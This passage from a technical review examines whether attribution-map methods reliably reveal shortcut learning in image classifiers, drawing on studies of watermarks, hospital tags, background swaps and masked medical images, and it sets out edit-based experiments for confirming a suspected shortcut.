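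The formulas for these methods suggest why. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, which was zero here, and basic LRP multiplies each input by its weight. A pale watermark has high pixel values under the usual encoding and low ones under the reversed encoding. Part of the apparent preference for salient marks therefore comes from the known problem that black pixels score zero when the baseline is black. This can't explain all of the preference, because Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance after the reversal. These two methods may respond more to its sharp edges.

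A second experiment used lightness as a cue that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar photographs, but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

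This time the researchers measured the share of attribution that went to the lightness values. For a network that had learned the shortcut, dark and bright photographs were equally informative, so lightness should have received a larger share in both. With four of the five methods, its share rose in bright photographs and fell in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Only Deconvolution gave lightness a larger share in both kinds of photograph when the network had learned the shortcut, and the same share in all photographs when it had not.

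### A cue can matter without being a shortcut

These experiments show that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut. They give less clear evidence on whether the maps are unfaithful, because a network can use pixels that don't help predict the label.

For example, the networks trained without the watermark had a lower AUC when it appeared, so it evidently changed some of their outputs, and a faithful map should assign it some attribution. Someone who took that attribution as a sign of a learned shortcut would be wrong about the training data but right that the watermark affected the network.

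A network trained with an uninformative watermark may also need to cancel it out. Suppose one pixel shows fur with a brightness of 3, and a neighbouring black pixel has a brightness of 0. A translucent watermark adds 2 to both, making them 5 and 2. The network can isolate the fur by subtracting the second pixel from the first, which gives 3 with or without the watermark. Statisticians call an input like the second pixel a suppressor, because it carries no information about the animal but the network needs it to correct the first pixel.

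| | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, no watermark | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, with watermark | 5 | −2 | 3 | 7 |

The watermark has no effect on the output, and the sum of the two scores correctly stays the same, but the sum of their absolute values more than doubles. Clark and colleagues used absolute values throughout, so their measure would show a large increase in importance. It also can't distinguish a watermark that consistently supports "dog" from one whose positive and negative pixel scores cancel out.

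Clark and colleagues argue that suppression wasn't the main cause. If it were, the watermark should have scored higher for networks trained with an uninformative watermark than for networks that had never seen one, but it scored lower. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish what the maps would have shown with their signs intact. Clark and colleagues also used only one kind of small network per experiment, with each method's default settings, and didn't compare the watermark's importance with the animal's.

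The study changes how much weight we should give older examples. LRP might well have highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photographs even if the classifier had not relied on it, so the evidence that it did comes from the edits to the tag.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone could find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. They used X-rays of children's hands sorted by bone age, X-rays of knees sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

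Adding a cue to the training data doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so they checked each network with a spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(\hat y(x^+)=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x^+$ is the same image with the cue added, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If a network assigns 100 hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 90 of these answers to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

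They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 high similarity. Four measures each compare a different pair of maps:

| Measure | First map | Second map | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut (K-SSD) | Shortcut network, image with cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | High |
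| Unknown shortcut (CCM) | Shortcut network, image without cue | Clean network, image without cue | Low |
| False alarm (FAM) | Clean network, image with cue | Shortcut network, image with cue | Low |
| False alarm, ideal map (FAM-GT) | Clean network, image with cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | Low |

The second measure covers cases where the auditor has no image with the cue. The auditor can then detect the shortcut only if the network's maps of ordinary images look odd.

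The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients (IG) and Guided Backprop (GBP). The results for the first three were similar, so the table shows only IG and GBP.

| Cue and measure | Hands, IG | Hands, GBP | Knees, IG | Knees, GBP | Dogs, IG | Dogs, GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag, unknown shortcut | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
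| Tag, false alarm | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag, false alarm, ideal map | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blur, unknown shortcut | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it (first row) or not (fourth row). On the dogs, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.79 for shortcut networks and 0.77 for clean ones. With plain gradients, the clean networks scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. Guided Backprop was best at marking the tag for shortcut networks but also had the most false alarms.

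The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone looking for it. However, an appendix table appears to give much higher scores, between 0.49 and 0.92, for networks that relied on the blur in hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

The ideal map is also somewhat too strict a standard. A network whose answer usually changes when the tag appears may still use the bones in the hand, so a faithful map could highlight both and score lower for it.

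The scores for unknown shortcuts are hard to interpret because there is no comparison between two clean networks. A similarity of 0.35 on images without the tag may not be an effect of the shortcut, because retraining alone can change maps at least that much, as Arun and colleagues found with SmoothGrad.

In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) reported that the average distance between SmoothGrad maps was 7.5 for two clean networks, and 15.9 for a clean network and one trained on images with a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor. The shortcut therefore changed the maps by more than chance. But to notice this, an auditor would need a clean network for the same task, which most auditors do not have.

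### Two hundred people

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants, chosen at random, were told about possible shortcuts.

Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad showed an attribution map. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) showed how much a class score depends on concepts defined with example images. Influence functions showed the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

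| Explanation | Clean, not warned | Clean, warned | Shortcut, not warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut classifier. TCAV has an advantage here because someone has to suspect the cue and collect examples of it before TCAV can score it. SmoothGrad had some effect, but its users still gave the shortcut classifier a 3, the middle of the scale, compared with a 4 for the clean one. A warning did not lower their rating of the shortcut classifier any further.

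*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study with a similar design, found the same difficulty. People who saw maps from a classifier that relied on the background varied widely in how they rated it and did not convincingly reject it, although they did reject classifiers with other faults. The students in the wolf and husky experiment did better, perhaps because the two revealing errors helped them.

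### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to Adebayo and colleagues' measures. They made ideal maps for a simple task with a striped shortcut and compared them with pure noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the false alarm measure, the ideal maps scored 0.990 and the noise scored 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities near zero for random images, so the scale probably depends on the type of map. But if the measure can barely distinguish a perfect map from noise, nearly equal scores such as 0.79 and 0.77 may come from maps that differ in important ways.

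Cardozo and colleagues instead used another network to detect the difference. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier network on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind a map came from. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

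The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The two datasets contained simple artificial images, flat white shapes in dSprites and coloured three-dimensional objects in 3dshapes. These are the scores for Integrated Gradients:

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the artefact | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the artefact |
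|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The most surprising result is in the last column, where the classifier recognised the shortcut networks almost perfectly from maps of images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class the artefact predicted. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would help a person do the same.

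Maps can therefore contain much more information about a shortcut than one can tell from the brightness of the highlighted mark. This does not contradict Clark and colleagues, who reduced each map to a single number. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same artefact, so it was not detecting an unknown shortcut. An auditor who could train those networks would already know what to look for. A more useful test would be whether a classifier trained on one artefact could recognise a different one.

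### Tests that included region methods

Clark and colleagues tested only pixel-level methods, as did Adebayo and colleagues in their comparison of attribution maps. Two other studies included region methods.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made sure their networks had to use the planted cue. They labelled photographs of birds at random, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the labels. They then changed every photograph with one of the two labels by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or altering its brightness or hue, usually in only part of the image. A network that classifies new photographs from this dataset with over 95% accuracy must rely on the change, and 70 of 100 networks reached that accuracy. Almost all the attribution in these networks' maps should therefore fall on the area where the change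 could appear.

None of the five methods consistently placed the attribution in the right area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution there, ahead of LIME, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and plain gradients. The area covered 40% of the image on average, so an even map would have scored 40%, which makes SHAP's result less impressive. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, but people most need a map for faint ones.

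The methods often found a watermark shortcut more easily when the watermark was present than when its absence determined the answer. Suppose a network answers "tern" if a photograph has a watermark in the corner and "crow" if it doesn't. LIME can hide a watermark but can't add one, so on a photograph without a watermark it can't show why the empty corner matters. An auditor who looks only at such photographs could therefore miss the shortcut.

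Zhou, Booth and colleagues also found a problem with the 2020 debugging study, which had included LIME and Kernel SHAP. Its networks learned to tell dogs from birds in pictures where each animal always had its own kind of background, and a correct map was expected to mark only the background. But a network that Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained on the same data could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so a map that marked the animal may have been right.

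Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested LIME and SHAP's Partition Explainer on chest X-rays. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise an enlarged heart and added one of three artefacts (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area at the bottom) to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. They measured how much of the artefact fell within the map's top 10% of pixels, and how much the map changed when they added the artefact. They used only images whose predicted class also changed.

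The Partition Explainer did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that a region is more likely to cover the whole of a small tag, while long, thin lines run through many regions that also contain a lot of ordinary X-ray. Among methods that explain an existing network, they recommend SHAP for finding shortcuts. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own explanations, gave more balanced results and was the only method to show the bright lines in a way people could easily interpret.

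Guided Backprop gave the artefacts similar scores whether or not they had appeared in training. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure because they expect a score of zero for networks trained without the artefact. But if they selected images for these networks in the same way as for the others, the artefact changed the prediction in every image, and a good map should have marked it. This is the same ambiguity as with the cats and dogs, so the test is better evidence about which shortcuts the methods miss than about false alarms.

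The shape of a cue also affects methods that use superpixels. In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues examined whether segmentation algorithms could isolate their cues. The algorithms gave the tag its own segment in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Would region methods raise the same false alarms?

Nobody in these studies applied LIME, region-level Shapley values or XRAI to the cat and dog networks, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

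SWAG is the most likely to share the problem. Like Clark and colleagues' measure, it averages absolute values, and it takes them from Guided Backprop, which had the most false alarms on the hospital tag. A superpixel with a conspicuous but harmless mark would probably score high.

XRAI is based on Integrated Gradients, which gave the watermark 1.6 to 2.4 times the average importance, but XRAI differs from the tested version in two ways. It uses both a black and a white baseline, so reversing the brightness code would only swap the two baselines. It also keeps the signs of the scores. In the two-pixel example, a segment containing both pixels would total 3 with or without the watermark, so it would raise no false alarm. If a segment border separated the pixels, one segment would rise from 3 to 5 and the other would fall from 0 to −2, so the watermark would affect the ranking.

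In a real network, even a segment that fits the watermark well can gain credit when the watermark leaves the output unchanged. Completeness fixes only the total credit over the whole image, so equal losses in other segments can offset the gain. XRAI may reduce this kind of false alarm, but the size of the effect is unknown. Clark and colleagues have published their code, so someone could test XRAI on the same networks.

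Removal methods should be less affected by salience, because they compare the classifier's outputs with and without a region. If the network doesn't use a mark, hiding the mark leaves the output unchanged, so even a bright mark scores zero. This assumes that the replacement pixels don't change the output themselves and that the region contains nothing else the network uses. A translucent watermark violates the second assumption, because hiding it also hides the fur underneath.

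Noise from random masks can also cause false alarms, as it did for RISE in the DiFull test. LIME draws random masks too, so a small positive weight for a mark may be due to chance.

Removal methods would also highlight suppressors. In the example, hiding only the second pixel raises the output from 3 to 5, so the pixel gets a score of −2, as with Integrated Gradients. The score is correct, but the pixel is not a shortcut. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents PatternLocal, a correction for false positives, and tests it on brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal highlighted fewer superpixels than LIME, and those it highlighted matched the lesions better. Neither method could recover the exact outline of a lesion that crossed a superpixel border.

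For removal methods, missing a cue may be a greater risk than raising a false alarm. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph of a band-aid in which LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of eight simple fills, including black and the superpixel's mean colour. A fill that resembles the original is a known problem, but the paper suggests that the outline of the hidden superpixel may also reveal what was there. A copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph could cause the same problem, because the network might recognise the tag from its outline alone, even when it is replaced by a long black rectangle.

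## How is a suspected shortcut confirmed?

An attribution map can suggest that a classifier uses a cue. To confirm this, a researcher has to edit only that cue in many images and compare the effect on the predictions with the effect of a control edit. LIME and other removal methods also alter images, but they hide regions drawn by an algorithm rather than a cue chosen by a person, and those regions may contain more than the cue.

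*Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass* used both steps. Its system judged from photographs whether 51 people had low muscle mass. For one of the system's networks, Grad-CAM placed 61.1% of the activation outside the face. This didn't establish that the background affected any decision, so the researchers also masked parts of the photographs and found that the system was sensitive to both the face and the background.

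Six kinds of experiment are common, and each has its own rival explanations.

| Experiment | Result that suggests reliance | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue from images that have it | Predictions change more often than after a control edit | The edit damages the object or leaves an odd patch |
| Paste the cue into images that lack it | Predictions change to the cue's class | The pasted cue covers real evidence or would confuse any network |
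| Hide the object and keep the rest | Accuracy stays well above chance | Real evidence outside the mask, or the mask's own outline |
| Swap backgrounds | Accuracy falls when the new background comes from another class | Rough edges, odd sizes and positions |
| Test on data from another source | Accuracy falls | Different patients, cameras or labelling habits |
| Retrain on balanced data | The new network no longer reacts to the cue | Other changes to the training data |

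### Removing people from tennis photographs

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, measured how much a classifier relies on one object to recognise another. Their method, SPIRE (spurious pattern identification and repair), needs images in which people have outlined the objects, such as those in the COCO dataset. It covers one object with a grey box, without covering the object to be recognised, and counts how often the prediction changes. Hiding the people in photographs of tennis rackets changed the classifier's prediction about the racket 63% of the time.

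The network failed to detect the racket when the player was removed, but still predicted a racket when only the racket was removed. A gradient map of one of these photographs had wrongly suggested that the player did not affect the network's prediction.

The grey boxes themselves may have caused some of the changes, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 63%, because hiding an object changed the prediction only 10.0% of the time on average over all pairs of objects. Unedited photographs also support the result, since the network recognised 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without. Rackets without players may be harder to see, but that can't explain the effect of the grey boxes. The case is convincing because the two tests agree and have different weaknesses.

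Counting how often two objects appear together is a poor substitute for testing the network. Among about 2,700 pairs of objects, SPIRE found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. One pair was toothbrushes and people, although people were no more common in toothbrush photographs than in the rest of the dataset. Plumb and colleagues then trained networks on 13 pairs with planted correlations, and for five of those pairs even a strong correlation did little or no harm.

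More recent work edits images with image generators, which leave no grey boxes but can change more than intended. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one disease finding at a time to normal chest X-rays. Four existing classifiers tended to give higher probabilities for other findings too, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as shortcut learning. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic. However, for most findings other than an enlarged heart, they also saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the edited images, so a classifier that reported one may have been right. Cooke and colleagues add that the edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see.

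### From suspicion to verdict: the copyright tag

In an invented example, attribution maps highlight the copyright tag on many horse photographs. An auditor collects 200 tagged photographs that the network labels "horse" and 500 untagged photographs of cows and sheep that it labels correctly, then makes four edits.

| Edit | Photographs | Changed answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint the tag as grass | 200 horses | 64 | 32% |
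| Repaint a patch of the same size in another corner | The same 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Paste the tag | 500 cows and sheep | 210, all to "horse" | 42% |
| Paste a scrambled tag in the same place | The same 500 | 10, all to "horse" | 2% |

Repainting as such rarely matters, so the tag accounts for about 29 of the 32 percentage points. Because each horse photograph gets both edits, the auditor can also compare them photograph by photograph. Suppose 4 photographs flip after either edit, 60 only when the tag disappears and 2 only when the control patch does. If the two edits were equally disruptive, the 62 photographs that flip after just one of them would split roughly evenly. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 2 is

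$$2\cdot\frac{\binom{62}{0}+\binom{62}{1}+\binom{62}{2}}{2^{62}} \approx 8\times10^{-16}.$$

The pasting rate, here 42%, is the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used. The scrambled tag has the same size, position and colours as the original tag, so its rate of 2% means that the network responds to the lettering and not to just any dark strip in the corner.

The network might still react to this lettering for reasons unrelated to the horse label. The auditor therefore trains a second network on data in which the tag is equally common in every class. If pasting the tag flips 3% of the second network's answers and pasting the scrambled tag flips 2%, the first network's reaction came from the link between tag and label in its training data. The first network therefore uses the tag as a shortcut, but not as its only cue, because it still classified 136 of the 200 horses as "horse" without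 the tag. In a test set of 1,000 horse photographs with 200 tagged ones like these, the tag would account for about 58 correct answers, or 5.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Testing both removal and pasting can reveal a shortcut that removal alone would miss. If removing the tag had flipped only 3% of the answers while pasting it still flipped 42%, the classifier would usually recognize the horses in the tagged photographs without the tag, but it would still often label a tagged cow a horse. Flip rates also don't capture score changes that leave the top answer the same, so recording the class scores is useful too.

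### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the results were:

| Photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
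| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

Accuracy is 20 points lower in the last row than in the first. Of those points, 14 are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, probably because of rough edges and other effects of cutting and pasting. Only the remaining 6 points measure reliance on the background's class. Over ten networks, this gap ranged from 6 to 22 points.

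For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. They tried many backgrounds for each object, so this worst-case figure is weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead a network in ordinary photographs.

One study tested classifiers on backgrounds with the object blanked out, but the shape of the blank area can reveal the class. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never seen a background, still classified about 23% of these images correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. It had probably learned how large each kind of object tends to be.

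Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, updated the experiment with 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP. They ranked backgrounds by how closely the class each background came from resembles the object's class, rather than calling each one right or wrong. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar backgrounds than on the most similar ones. The gap remained after they accounted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges. Newer models therefore still depend on backgrounds.

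The pattern depends on how one measures similarity. Bersch and colleagues measured it by how trained classifiers represent the classes, and measures based on language or on a dictionary of categories gave different curves. A minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature, showed the opposite trend. Bersch and colleagues removed the original objects using a generative model with human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such models because one might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

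### Hiding the lungs and the optic disc

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical classifiers still work when the relevant anatomy is missing. Researchers only need to know where the evidence should be to run this test, so they can use it without suspecting a particular cue.

They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish dataset PadChest, labelled for five conditions, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from Chákṣu, a glaucoma dataset. They made five versions of each image: the full image, two with the lungs or optic disc removed, and two with only the lungs or disc kept. In each pair, one version was cut along the exact outline and the other along a rectangle around it. They trained five copies of a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested every network on all five versions.

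For all five lung conditions, networks trained on full X-rays did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. The preprint, *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024), gives the AUCs for effusion, or fluid around the lungs:

| What the network trained on full X-rays could see | AUC for effusion |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, exact outline | 0.47 |
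| Only the lungs, rectangle | 0.91 |

These numbers look like strong evidence of a shortcut, but there are other possible explanations. Fluid collects around the lungs and the heart lies between them, so a mask that covers exactly the lungs can leave real evidence of effusion or an enlarged heart in view. The 0.47 may also be low because the network was trained only on full X-rays, not on lungs against a black background. Networks trained on isolated lungs reached at least 0.85 for effusion, so the lungs did contain enough information to detect it.

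The networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle missing provide stronger evidence of a shortcut. Their AUC was at least 0.74 for every condition, including pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks must have used more information from the margins than those three facts. The rectangle's size could have helped, since it reveals the size of the lungs.

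The eye photographs seemed to give the opposite result. The table shows networks trained and tested on the same version.

| Visible part | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, rectangle | 0.64 |
| No disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| No disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance, as they should. Sourget and colleagues then checked for a shortcut inside the disc. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the proportions of the disc and the cup at its centre, but the disc's overall size is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers enlarged the masks for glaucoma images only, the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0. They conclude that the network responds to disc size. However, a larger mask also reveals a ring of tissue around the disc, so the network may have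 responded to the ring. Either way, a network can use the correct region and still rely on a shortcut.

The researchers also ran SHAP on superpixels with 1,000 evaluations, which pointed to some specific suspected shortcuts. For enlarged hearts, it highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart, but pacemakers remain only a suspected shortcut because the study reports no test that removed or added them. When the lungs were missing, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the X-ray where nothing explained the highlighting. On the eye photographs, it marked the image border, which differs between the dataset's three cameras. It also marked the disc, which would have been reassuring without the size test.

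A radiology resident with five years of experience then read 75 X-rays, three for each combination of condition and version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This supports the idea that the networks use something doctors don't. But he also found the full images difficult, partly because nobody had told him the beam's direction, and he was the only reader.

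### Other sources and balanced data

The network trained on full X-rays had an AUC of only 0.72 for effusion on American X-rays. Like the outside-hospital tests of pneumonia and COVID-19 networks, this result shows that something fails to transfer but not what. Sourget and colleagues expected the networks trained without lungs to do worst, and they scored between 0.51 and 0.63 over the five conditions. Networks trained on the exact lung outline did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. Neither kind had been trained on the full X-rays they were tested on, so their low scores are weak evidence about shortcuts. A good result on outside images can also mislead if those images share the correlation, as new photographs of waterbirds on water would.

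Retraining on balanced data tests the cause more directly, provided the balancing doesn't introduce a new cue. If every added image with a grey box contains a tennis racket, the model can learn to predict "racket" from the box. SPIRE therefore adds equal numbers of edited images with and without rackets. On the full COCO dataset, this raised average precision (a measure of detection quality) on balanced data only from 46.2 to 47.3. The gain was much larger, from 48.9 to 83.2, on a task of telling runways from streets, where hiding the airplanes had changed 50.7% of the answers for runways.

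Testing a retrained network with the same kind of edit used to retrain it can make it look better than it is. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still predicted medical devices on X-rays after an image generator had removed them, and a version retrained on generated images did not. The retrained classifier may have learned what X-rays without devices look like, or it may only have learned to recognize the generator's output. Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem by judging their retrained networks mainly on unedited photographs.

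### Cues that nobody can cut out

A scanner's texture or a slight difference in sharpness has no outline, so there is no distinct region to repaint and no area free of the cue for a control patch. Hiding the lungs can still reveal that such a cue exists, because the cue remains in the margins, but this test can't identify it. Good accuracy on the lungs alone doesn't rule out such a cue, since it covers the lungs as well.

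Someone who knows which cue to test can try changing the whole image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this with the direction of the X-ray beam, which alters the appearance of the entire chest. They trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which beam direction predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees, then used a generator to produce an image of each patient from the other direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% with the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

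The 11% is a useful baseline because the edit changed some predictions even in a network with no planted shortcut. The generator may have altered the appearance of the disease. In a separate check of edits to the beam direction, another classifier's effusion prediction matched the original label in only 73% of the edited images. A single flip rate from this generator would therefore be hard to interpret, but the same generator produced the edits for all ten networks, so its errors can't easily explain the rise.

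Other cues are harder to edit because changing them also changes the evidence for the diagnosis. Making a patient look 30 years older changes the bones and the heart, so a doctor's diagnosis might reasonably change too. The alternative is to compare real patients of different ages who are otherwise as similar as possible, but they may still differ in ways nobody recorded.
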